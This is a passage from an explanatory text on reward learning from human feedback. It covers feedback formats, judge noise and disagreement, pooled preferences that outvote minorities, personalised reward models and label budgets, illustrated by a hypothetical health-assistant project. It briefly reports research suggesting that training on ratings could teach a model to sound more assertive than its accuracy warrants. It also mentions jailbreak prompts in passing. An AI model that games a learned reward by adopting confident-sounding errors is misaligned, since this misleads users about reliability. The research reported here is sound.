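The propositions therefore apply to the full set of possible comparisons, each answered without error. They don't imply that a single comparison is more informative than a single demonstration, and in the researchers' experiment it was less informative. In a small grid with two features, they drew between 1 and 20 pieces of error-free feedback at random and measured the share of possible utilities still consistent with it, repeating this 100 times for each amount. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every amount, and even one left only a small share. Comparisons did nearly as well from about 15 onwards. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off at a much larger share.

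That experiment counted pieces of feedback, not the time people would take to give them. Christiano's judges needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 15 to 20 comparisons would take 45 to 100 seconds. A person who needs several minutes to guide a robot through a task might teach it more by spending that time comparing clips. The experiment also used perfect demonstrations, which people rarely give.

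More feedback of any kind cannot make up for a narrow set of situations. Larian and colleagues prove this by changing the true weights in a direction in which no two paths in the first environment differ. The changed utility is consistent with every judgement anyone could give there, but it ranks some paths in a second environment in the wrong order. In the health project, if every training question came from an adult, no number of judgements would determine how much the doctors care about correct doses for children.

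The choice of cases can reverse which feedback format works better. In mazes with lava, emergency stops worked better than comparisons when the researchers picked the feedback at random. Avoiding the lava mattered most, and stops tended to come just before the robot entered it, while randomly chosen pairs of paths rarely differed in whether they touched it.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

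A grid with two features is a long way from a realistic task. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a larger test with ten control tasks. Six involved simulated bodies learning to move, one a robot arm and three driving on a highway. The researchers produced six kinds of feedback from programs that had access to the true score or to expert policies:

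- **Ratings** gave a short segment of behaviour a mark from 1 to 10.
- **Comparisons** picked the better of two segments.
- **Demonstrations** showed an expert policy at work.
- **Corrections** replaced a segment with a better one by an expert from the same starting point.
- **Descriptions** gave the average value of a group of similar situations and actions.
- **Descriptive preferences** picked the better of two such groups.

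For each kind of feedback, the team used 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups. They fitted reward models to the ratings and descriptions with squared error and to the other kinds with the logistic loss, treating each demonstration as better than random behaviour. They then trained a new policy on each reward model.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Other feedback formats often matched or beat comparisons. On three tasks, some policies did as well as the experts, but on others, including the swimming task, they did much worse than policies trained on the true score.

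These results are weak evidence on whether people should describe instead of compare, because no humans took part. A program computed each description by averaging the true score over a group, and the reward model learned from a number attached to a single step. A comparison supplied at most one bit about two whole segments, so the model also had to infer which of up to 100 steps made the difference. No person could state the exact average value of 10,000 groups of joint angles and movements. Descriptions may have done well here mainly because they gave the model much more information about the true score.

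Metz and colleagues also added errors of similar size to each format. Scores learned from descriptions stayed closest to the true ones, while those learned from ratings and comparisons moved further away. Averaging over a group probably helps, since it moves the target away from any single odd case. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that the errors stopped the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar segments.

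They found that a reward model's correlation with the true score was a poor guide to how well the policy would do. In a task with a four-legged body, the learned scores followed the true ones closely but the policy performed badly, while in a task with a humanoid body, the correlation was lower but the policy came close to expert level. A reward model fitted to demonstrations can score most behaviour inaccurately and still score expert behaviour highest, which may be enough to train a good policy for that task.

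### Asking why

People can often say why they prefer something. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that learns from both the features people mention and those they leave out. If someone says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape, the method infers that its weight didn't matter to that choice.

Suppose two numbers describe each mushroom, and the first is how poisonous it is. A person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and mentions only the poison. The algorithm swaps the second number between the two mushrooms and adds a comparison in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1). If the mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions one, swapping every combination of the other five turns one answer into 32 comparisons. Peng and colleagues also asked which mushroom had the better colour, the better shape and so on, and added a logistic loss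 for these answers.

In simulations, this recovered the true utility from fewer examples than plain comparisons did, especially when only one of the six features mattered. The researchers also tested it with messier reasons in a flight-booking task, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract the features mentioned in descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. The method again learned faster than plain comparisons, on average over 20 utilities.

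The researchers then tested the method on 36 people, who each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. Twelve made plain comparisons, twelve also judged each feature, and twelve judged each feature and described what mattered. The reward models fitted to the third group's answers, which were the most detailed, were again the most accurate. The third group did not take significantly longer than the first, but groups of twelve are too small to rule out a real difference. The second group took longer and found the task harder, even though it had less to do than the third, which suggests that chance differences between the groups affected the results.

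A more serious limitation is that the researchers gave participants the formula for a mushroom's tastiness and taught them to calculate it. The study therefore shows that people can report the features in a formula they were given, but not that they know which features drive their own preferences.

A judge may also leave out a feature because it is the same in both options. For example, a judge comparing two answers about headaches won't mention the dose if both give the same correct one. Peng and colleagues swap only values that appear in the pair, so swapping these doses does no harm. A version of the method that treated unmentioned features as irrelevant everywhere would learn that doses don't matter. Swapping is also hard to do with text. An engineer can exchange the weights of two mushrooms in a table, but exchanging the tone of two answers means rewriting both.

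### Comments in place of comparisons

A comment can state both a reason and a direction for improvement. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) let people watch one robot movement and type a comment such as "move farther from the stove".

To learn from such comments, the researchers first trained a model to represent both movements and comments as lists of numbers. They trained it on pairs of movements with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first, so that adding a comment's numbers to a movement's numbers gives the numbers for an imagined, improved movement. The reward model then learns from each comment that the imagined movement should score higher than both the movement the person saw and the movements that other comments would have produced. The second comparison applies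 the idea of an implicit set, since a person who asked for more distance could have asked for more speed instead. In simulations, using both comparisons worked better than using either alone.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon near a pan, once through comments and once through comparisons, with 20 questions each time. Every five questions, they rated the movement that the reward model currently scored highest. Comments led to better ratings over the whole session, and average survey scores were 23.9% higher. Each comment took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including the typing, because people watched one movement instead of two and didn't have to choose between movements they found almost equally good. However, eight people called comparisons convenient, and only six said so of comments.

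The time saved per question doesn't include the preparation. Before anyone could teach the robot, the researchers recorded 321 movements and prepared 496 sentences about the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. Comments about objects missing from that preparation may not work, and vague warnings such as "be careful around that stove" may not either. With only ten people and one kitchen task, chance could also easily have affected the results.

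In Hirota's simulations, the reward model trained on comparisons kept getting better at predicting choices between ordinary movements, but the movement it ranked first got worse. As with Metz's correlations, accuracy on typical cases didn't ensure that the top-ranked option was good.

### Starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons

Engineers can also use feedback formats in sequence. Bıyık points out that people often demonstrate tasks to robots poorly, because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints and human attention is limited. If engineers assume too high a β, they will mistake these slips for preferences and infer, for example, that a person who steers a robot arm jerkily with a joystick likes jerky movement.

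Bıyık's remedy, called DemPref, begins with a few demonstrations, which give a rough idea of which weights are plausible. The robot then generates movements for the person to compare and uses the answers to refine the estimate. Both kinds of feedback can enter one calculation because each has a probability under any given utility:

P(u given all feedback) ∝ P(u) × P(demonstrations given u) × P(comparisons given u)

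The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(u) is how plausible the utility seemed beforehand. Engineers can give demonstrations a lower β than comparisons, so that a clumsy path counts for less. Collecting demonstrations first and comparisons second fits what Larian's team found: demonstrations removed most of the ambiguity at once and added little afterwards, while comparisons kept reducing it. Bıyık reports that learning with comparisons outperforms the standard approach of using demonstrations alone.

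Stiennon's team followed a similar order with language models, but they trained the first policy directly on human-written summaries, without inferring a utility from them. Comparisons then taught the policy to write better summaries than those examples, because a person can recognise a better summary than they would write.

Adding feedback formats doesn't always help. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of their six formats and averaged the scores, either equally or with more weight on the models that seemed more certain. The combination matched the best single format on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the average format, and sometimes worse. A model's estimate of its certainty may be wrong, and averaging can mix good scores with bad ones. Early results suggested that a few well-chosen formats work better than all six, but how to choose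 them is still an open question.

### Doing, recognising and explaining

The choice of format depends largely on what the person can do. Demonstrations suit tasks that people can do well in reasonable time, such as writing a clear answer about a common cold. Comparisons are better when people can recognise a good result but can't produce one, as with the backflip. Corrections fall between the two and work well when the draft is nearly right.

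Explanations are most useful for cases too rare to appear in a sample. A pharmacist can say in one sentence that children shouldn't take aspirin unless a doctor prescribes it. Comparisons would teach this rule only if some pairs happened to include one answer that followed it and one that didn't. But the explanation helps only if the pharmacist thinks of the rule and the engineers can connect it to the right answers.

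The health team could mix these formats. Suppose a doctor and a pharmacist each cost 120 dollars an hour, and the doctor takes 15 minutes to write an answer while the pharmacist takes 5 minutes to correct a draft. A hundred written answers cost 3,000 dollars and 200 corrections cost 2,000, which leaves 15,000 of the 20,000 dollars for 15,000 comparisons. The doctor's answers would give the assistant a reasonable starting point. The pharmacist should correct drafts about doses, where ordinary judges may miss mistakes. If a correction changes only the dose, the engineers know what made the new version better.

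Written reasons are harder to justify for every comparison. They double the time per comparison in this project, so each reason has to improve the reward model at least as much as another comparison would. That is most likely when two answers differ in several ways. If one answer has the safer dose and the other the kinder tone, the judge's choice alone won't show which difference decided it, but a few words of explanation will.

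## Errors and disagreement among judges

The health team budgets 1 dollar per comparison, as if its judges were interchangeable. Their choices can introduce errors into the reward model in three ways. A judge may make a random error, such as clicking the wrong answer when tired or choosing differently on another day because the two answers were similarly good. A judge may also make a systematic error, such as believing a wrong dose because the answer states it confidently, as most people without medical training would. Finally, a parent may want a short answer where a retired nurse wants a full one. Neither is mistaken, but a reward model that gives each answer a single score will be wrong for at least one of them.

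Asking again helps to tell these cases apart.

| Source of the problem | Same judge, asked again | Another judge | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | May change the answer | May answer differently | More judgements |
| Systematic misjudgement | Repeats the wrong answer | Usually gives the same wrong answer | Expertise, reference material, a narrower question |
| Real difference | Repeats the answer | Answers differently | More people, and a record of who gave each answer |

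### How often judges agree

Repeated questions give a rough measure of slips. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If a person has a stable preference in every pair and reports it correctly with probability p, the two answers match with probability

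p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. On that assumption, one label in five was a slip. The sample is small enough that the 68% could be off by about 11 points either way, and some people may have changed their minds. The researchers had also already discarded 151 of their 972 original judgements, for reasons such as failed attention checks.

Agreement between people is usually reported as kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

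κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people choosing at random between two options agree half the time, so 75% agreement gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.5. In recent studies, agreement varied widely between tasks. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged 400 pairs of responses in conversations about dementia care, with a kappa of 0.52. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people followed an explicit protocol with four possible verdicts. Their kappa was 0.71, and all three gave the same verdict on 70 of 100 items. People judging which of two arguments was more persuasive for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed 56.0% of the time, which is 0.118 on a similar scale. These were small checks on particular tasks, so they don't give a typical rate for large preference datasets.

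A clear protocol probably helps, but the task with the protocol also had more definite answers. A team can investigate why its own judges disagree by comparing how often each judge gives the same answer twice with how often different judges agree on the same pairs. If judges match their own earlier answers 80% of the time but match each other only 60% of the time, slips can't explain all the disagreement. Neither figure reveals a mistake that every judge makes.

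### Mistakes that judges share

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether overall quality scores reflect factual errors. Paid online workers checked for ten types of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Other workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less.

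The raters may have missed the false statements, or noticed them and not minded. Noise may also have shrunk the estimated penalty, because workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 versus 0.94 on another scale that corrects for chance agreement).

A second experiment showed that people miss errors, especially in confident writing. Hosking's team instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, then checked a sample of the outputs for factual errors. The workers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels are not a perfectly neutral standard.

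Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), so training on such scores could teach a policy to write more assertively. Outputs from Llama 2, a Meta model trained on human preferences, were more assertive than the other models' outputs of the same rated quality. This is only preliminary evidence, since the models differed in many other ways.

Asking about facts separately is only a partial remedy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses written for a different request. Workers correctly rated these lower than the proper response over 97% of the time, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though a text on the wrong subject can be entirely true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression influenced the workers' other answers, and they suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained, knowledgeable group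 of judges.

The health team could match each question to people who can answer it. A pharmacist could check doses against a reference book, and members of the public could then judge which of two correct answers is easier to follow. The team should tell the public judges whether to reward brevity, or tell them that they can decide this themselves.

### Repeats or new pairs

With a fixed budget, the team can collect several labels on each pair or one label on each of several pairs. Suppose each label is right 75% of the time and the errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three labels are right or exactly two are:

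0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

A label that is right with probability p carries this many bits about which response is better:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A majority vote of three therefore carries about 0.37 bits. Using the same three judgements to label different pairs gives 0.19 bits each, or 0.57 in total. Keeping all three votes on one pair, so that the model can distinguish 3–0 from 2–1, raises the 0.37 to only 0.45.

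Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to majority votes also exaggerates the gaps between scores. If 75% of judges prefer A to B, the fitted gap should be 1.1 points. But 84% of three-person majorities will favour A, and fitting the model to those votes gives a gap of 1.7.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also reports, from experiments with emotion labels, that spreading labels across items beat concentrating them in all 15 budget settings tested, with a statistically significant difference in 14. In three datasets, a second extra label on the same item reduced the prediction loss only 32 to 38% as much as the first. The aim was to predict a panel's votes, so the exact figures may not carry over to preferences.

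Repeat judgements are still worthwhile in a test set, because without them the team doesn't know how noisy the labels are. Suppose a reward model agrees with 70% of test labels, and its errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. If 75% of the labels are right, the model picks the better response 90% of the time. If 90% of the labels are right, it does so only 75% of the time.

Tests that compare systems may need many raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how to divide a budget between items and raters. A strict rater tends to be strict on every item, so ratings from the same person are not fully independent. When the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item for one measure of error rose from 40 to 100 in a chatbot safety dataset and from 9 to 20 in a toxicity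 dataset.

Repeated labels are also justified for rare, high-stakes questions, provided the errors are slips. Taking the majority of five labels on a question about a child's dose would raise the chance of a correct verdict from 75% to 90%. But if a confident wrong answer misleads most judges, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five has only a 32% chance. At 120 dollars an hour, a two-minute judgement from the pharmacist costs 4 dollars, less than five ordinary labels.

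Measuring disagreement requires repeated judgements of the same item. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method that trains on the share of judges preferring each response, which requires at least two labels per pair. One of the source datasets had a single label for most pairs, so the researchers could use only a small part of it.

### Judgements that engineers misread

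A careful, honest judgement can still mislead the reward model if engineers make the wrong assumption about how people compare things. When people compare clips of behaviour, engineers usually assume that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

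regret = value of the starting point − (reward during the clip + value of the end point)

The value of a point is the total reward someone could still collect by acting as well as possible from there.

Suppose a van is five moves from its destination and each move has a reward of −1. One clip shows it making two moves towards the destination, and another shows it making two moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that judges will split evenly. If we leave out the reward for arriving, which is the same in both cases, the starting point is worth −5 and the end points are worth −3 and −7. The regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of judges will prefer the first clip.

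Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. They taught people the rewards, which included 50 dollars for reaching the destination and a 50-dollar penalty for hitting a sheep, then asked them to compare pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss in predicting these preferences was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. Reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when training sets were small. Both models did well with large training sets, though the regret model was usually slightly better.

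The wrong assumption can even reverse the goal when a task has no fixed length. Comparisons of equally long clips depend only on differences in summed reward, so they can't rule out a reward function that adds 2 points to every move. That turns a penalty of 1 point per move into a reward of 1, and the best policy is then to drive around forever without delivering anything.

The regret model assumes that judges can recognise good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks, and it takes more computation to fit. Using the model makes no difference when judges compare two complete responses to the same prompt, because both start from the same place and nothing follows them. It could matter if the health team asked people to judge parts of a conversation. For example, asking how much a child weighs doesn't help the parent immediately, but it makes a safe answer about the dose possible.

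Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit the preference model instead of changing the model. In most of their experiments, they steered one group towards summed reward and another towards regret, and compared each with a control group.

| Change | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
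|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's summed reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

Only the last three changes are practical, since the first requires knowing the true reward. To reword the question, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or one about better decision-making. They suspect that the training in regret failed to transfer because people found it tiring to calculate regret and then learn a new game. People in that group reported more trouble concentrating than those taught to use summed reward.

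Most of the changes led to better reward functions, but closer agreement with a model didn't guarantee this. People taught to use summed reward followed it closely, yet their answers produced worse reward functions than the control group's. The researchers' explanation is that summed reward can leave the true reward undetermined.

Training judges may change what they report about their own values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward, but their experiments can't fully test this because they gave everyone the reward function to use. They also cite research in which people overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would shape a learning system. Rewording a question to clear up an ambiguity is easier to defend than teaching judges to ignore where a path leads, since they may care where it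 leads.

### When pooling outvotes a minority

Engineers usually train a reward model on everyone's comparisons without including who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. In its example, a college admissions chatbot is trained on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms poorer students badly.

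For example, suppose 80 of 100 students prefer an answer without the grant information by 1 point, and 20 prefer one with it by 10 points. Including the information is better by 1.2 points on average. Under Bradley-Terry, the 80 students choose the answer without it 73% of the time, and the other 20 almost never do. The answer without it therefore wins 58% of comparisons, and the fitted reward model scores it 0.34 points higher. The 20 students' stronger preference has little extra effect because they can't choose the answer with the information more than 100% of the time.

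Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to appear, pooled Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their Borda count:

Borda(A) = the average, over the other responses B, of P(A preferred to B)

Pooling judgements can put a response first even if most people prefer another. Suppose 60 judges prefer a thorough answer to a short one, and the short one to a bare instruction to see a doctor. The other 40 prefer the short answer to the bare instruction, and the bare instruction to the thorough answer. The thorough answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. The short answer wins 40% against the thorough one and 100% against the bare instruction, so it ranks first with an average of 70%. The 60 judges could put the thorough answer first by pretending to prefer the bare instruction to the short answer, which would cut the short answer's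 average to 40%. Pooling therefore gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

Fitting scores to stated utilities with squared error recovers the average utility instead, which would favour including the grant information. However, averaging assumes that a point of utility means the same to everyone. Stating utilities in money doesn't solve this, since a low-income student may need the information most but be able to pay least.

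Siththaranjan's team suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each response, because a wide range can reveal hidden disagreement. Their method detected the conflict in a dataset where some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Giving lower scores to responses with a wide range also made the reward model less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The range doesn't resolve the disagreement, so developers still have to decide whose preferences should count, or let the assistant respond differently to different people.

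### More judges, and people nobody asked

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) argues for reward models that adapt to each person. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other, always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% dissatisfied.

They also prove a bound on how far the loss measured on the judges' comparisons can be from the loss over the whole population of users. With m judges who each make n comparisons, and with m large, the bound is roughly proportional to

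√((W/n + B) / m)

Here W is how much the loss varies within one person's comparisons, and B is how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per judge shrink W/n but don't affect B, so with a fixed group of judges some error remains however many questions they answer. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different, randomly drawn person. The result assumes that judges represent the users, so recruiting more people of the same kind wouldn't have the same benefit.

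To adapt to individuals, Barreto's team treat utility as a weighted sum of features, as in the example of the robot and the rug. The features are the same for everyone, but their weights differ from person to person. The model learns the features from many judges' comparisons, each labelled with the judge who made it. For a new person, it keeps the features and fits only the weights, using logistic regression on that person's comparisons.

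The researchers tested this with simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model predicted their other choices about 70% of the time. The large language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance given the same ten examples. Thirty comparisons were enough for the model to adapt well. In a more realistic test, the researchers used published reward models as the users, and in most cases the method matched or beat models that did not account for who was judging. However, the researchers had removed examples with little disagreement, and neither test used real people as new users.

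In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) avoid refitting by giving their model a new person's earlier choices as input, from which it predicts the next one. They prove that a simplified version of the model can remain wrong about some people however many choices it is given, and conclude that adaptation needs more than binary choices. That conclusion is too broad, because the proof covers only one simple architecture and, under the Bradley-Terry model, logistic regression can estimate a person's weights from binary choices alone.

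Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They assume that evidence for one option builds up at a rate proportional to the utility gap, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. Large gaps then produce fast, consistent choices. If choices count as +1 or −1,

utility gap = ½ × average choice / average time

In a simulation by Sun and colleagues with GPT-2, a small language model, accuracy without response times fell from 92.5% for familiar kinds of people to 69.4% for unfamiliar ones. With response times, it fell from 90.5% to 87.5%. They then used 42 people's real choices between foods. After 16 examples from people left out of training, accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them.

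Response times would be harder to use in the health project. People can choose between familiar foods quickly, but judges spend most of a two-minute comparison reading, so a long response time may only mean that the answers were long. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that response times may be difficult to measure reliably outside a laboratory.

### How many people the health team should hire

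Under Barreto's bound, it is best to ask as many people as possible, but the bound doesn't include the cost of instructing them. Suppose each new judge needs ten minutes of paid instruction, which costs 5 dollars, and W is ten times B. The table shows what 20,000 dollars could buy. Its values come from the rough form of the bound, scaled to equal 100 for 20 judges.

| Judges | Comparisons each | Total comparisons | Relative bound |
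|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 995 | 19,900 | 100 |
| 200 | 95 | 19,000 | 33 |
| 1,333 | 10 | 13,330 | 17 |
| 3,333 | 1 | 3,333 | 26 |

Going from 20 judges to 200 takes only 900 more comparisons and cuts the bound by two-thirds. Whether to add still more judges depends on how much it costs to instruct them and how much people differ. If instructing a judge costs as much as c comparisons, the best number of comparisons per judge is √(cW/B), or about 7 here. Longer instruction raises that number, and greater differences between people lower it.

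The team can estimate W and B in a pilot by giving 100 people the same 20 pairs, which would cost 2,500 dollars including instruction. If nearly all the variation is within people, a smaller, better-trained group makes more sense. A few hundred judges would also be easier to check for careless work than 1,333. If the team wants the assistant to adapt to individual users, many judges will need to make more than seven comparisons each, so that the model can learn which differences between people are stable.

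## How many judgements are needed

Whether 20,000 comparisons are enough for the health team depends on how fast a reward model improves with more labels. Earlier projects used anywhere from a few hundred comparisons to more than a million.

### From 700 comparisons to 1.4 million

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of their standard robot tasks, and the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each. Most of the agents playing them learned a lot, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level. Judging took between 30 minutes and 5 hours, depending on the experiment.

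The team also trained on answers that a program computed from the true score, which gives an idea of how much human error hinders learning. On most robot tasks, human answers were between 50% and 100% as useful as computed ones. On the games, a set of human answers often did about as well as a set of computed ones that was 40% smaller. Human answers did better than computed ones with a four-legged robot, apparently because the researchers had asked judges to favour clips in which it stood upright.

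Language models took many more judgements. Stiennon's team released about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, judges ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. *Llama 2* (2023), on Meta's chat models, lists 166,353 comparisons from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and 1,418,091 that Meta collected.

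Meta's total is so large partly because the team collected new labels every week to keep the reward model accurate as the assistant's writing changed.

Later figures are harder to find. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that recent releases don't disclose how the companies collect human feedback. NVIDIA has published more. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs. About 50,000 came from two public datasets with human labels, and the rest included pairs that matched a deliberately bad response from a strong language model with a good response from a weaker one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the data from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which combines human preferences from public datasets with synthetic safety examples. Outside the large developers,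 *RightDiff* (2026) draws about 109,000 pairs from four public sources and uses 55,000 of them for training.

| Project | Task | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated robots | 700 comparisons per task |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Atari games | 5,500 comparisons per game |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | 64,832 comparisons |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Following instructions | Rankings for 33,207 prompts |
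| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 | Chat | 166,353 comparisons |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Chat | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025 | Chat, science and code | 82,000 pairs, some synthetic |

The drop after 2023 doesn't prove that 82,000 labels can now achieve what 1.4 million did, because the projects started from different models and had different goals. The companies that disclose nothing may also be collecting far more.

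### What another doubling adds

Developers usually track accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the judge's chosen response higher. In *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions with a web browser, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by 0.4%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites an earlier study's gain of 1.1% per doubling of comparisons and reports gains of 2.4 to 4.7% on a safety dataset. Larger models gained less from each doubling.

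Anthropic's researchers fitted a formula to their helpfulness data, with P for the number of parameters in the reward model and D for the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

If log is the natural logarithm, each doubling of the data adds about 1 percentage point. A reward model with 100 billion parameters would reach 70% with the health team's 20,000 comparisons and 73% with 200,000. The formula fitted only the helpfulness data. With another mix of data, the results changed so sharply between small and large models that the researchers could not find a simple rule.

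A three-point gain in measured accuracy may understate the real improvement, because some of the test labels are wrong. If only 75% of them are right, as in the earlier example, a rise in measured accuracy from 70% to 73% means that the model picks the better response 96% of the time instead of 90%, so the extra labels would remove more than half of its mistakes.

Average accuracy also mixes easy and hard pairs. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with its judges on 63.2% of pairs overall, but on 80.7% of those where they called one response "significantly better" and only 54.7% of those where they called the difference negligible or were unsure. According to *Llama 2*, the clear-cut pairs matter most for improving the assistant, so a separate learning curve for them would be useful.

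Measuring these gains also requires labels. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. With a test set of that size, an accuracy of 70% typically varies by about 1.4 points by chance, which is more than the gain from doubling the training data under Anthropic's formula. Testing two models on the same pairs removes some of this noise from the comparison.

More labels don't reliably improve performance on other kinds of test. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also measured accuracy on RewardBench, a general test for reward models, and found that larger training sets sometimes lowered it.

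### Error and the number of features

Statistical theory gives a rate for the simplest case, in which nobody uses earlier answers to choose the next question. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of d features, as in the example of the robot and the rug, and engineers estimate the weights from n comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that, apart from a small term for the level of confidence,

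typical error in the predicted gap ≤ C × √(d / n)

The typical error is the root-mean-square error in the estimated difference between two utilities, over the pairs in the training data. Halving it takes four times as many labels, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of labels needed for the same error.

If most pairs are evenly matched and the Bradley-Terry model is right, C is about 2. With 1,000 features and 20,000 comparisons, the typical error is 0.45 points. If the true gap between two responses is 1 point, 73% of judges should prefer the better one, but the fitted model could easily predict 63% or 81%. With 80,000 comparisons, the typical error falls to 0.22 points.

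The guarantee covers only differences that occur in the training data. Suppose one feature records whether an answer gives a safe dose for a small child, and only 1% of the pairs differ on it. The team then learns the weight of that feature from 200 comparisons instead of 20,000, so the error in the weight is about ten times as large as if every pair differed. If no pair differs on the feature, its weight is unknown, but the formula does not show this because it averages over pairs in which the feature never matters.

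The constant C also grows with the largest gap in utility. Comparing two responses 5 points apart provides about 38 times less information about the gap than comparing two equally good ones. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the largest utility. Pairing good answers with obviously bad ones therefore wastes comparisons.

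The highest-scoring response can be a poor one even when the average error is small. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the top-scoring response is, on average, at least 0.1 points worse than the best one, however many comparisons are collected. A response that appears in only a few comparisons can win them by luck and so score far too high. They correct for this by giving each response the lowest value that the data reasonably allow, which penalises rarely judged responses. The policy's shortfall then shrinks as √(d/n), multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the best responses. They also prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

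That coverage factor can be very large. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) discusses proofs that a learner may need about as many samples as the starting policy takes to produce the best response. If the first version of the health assistant writes the ideal answer once in 10,000 attempts, the team will probably have to sample thousands of answers before a judge sees the ideal one.

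Real data also violate the theory's assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that teams often choose comparisons based on earlier answers, that annotators differ, and that the preference model may be wrong. Any of these can make the usual confidence intervals too narrow.

### Why pretrained models need fewer labels

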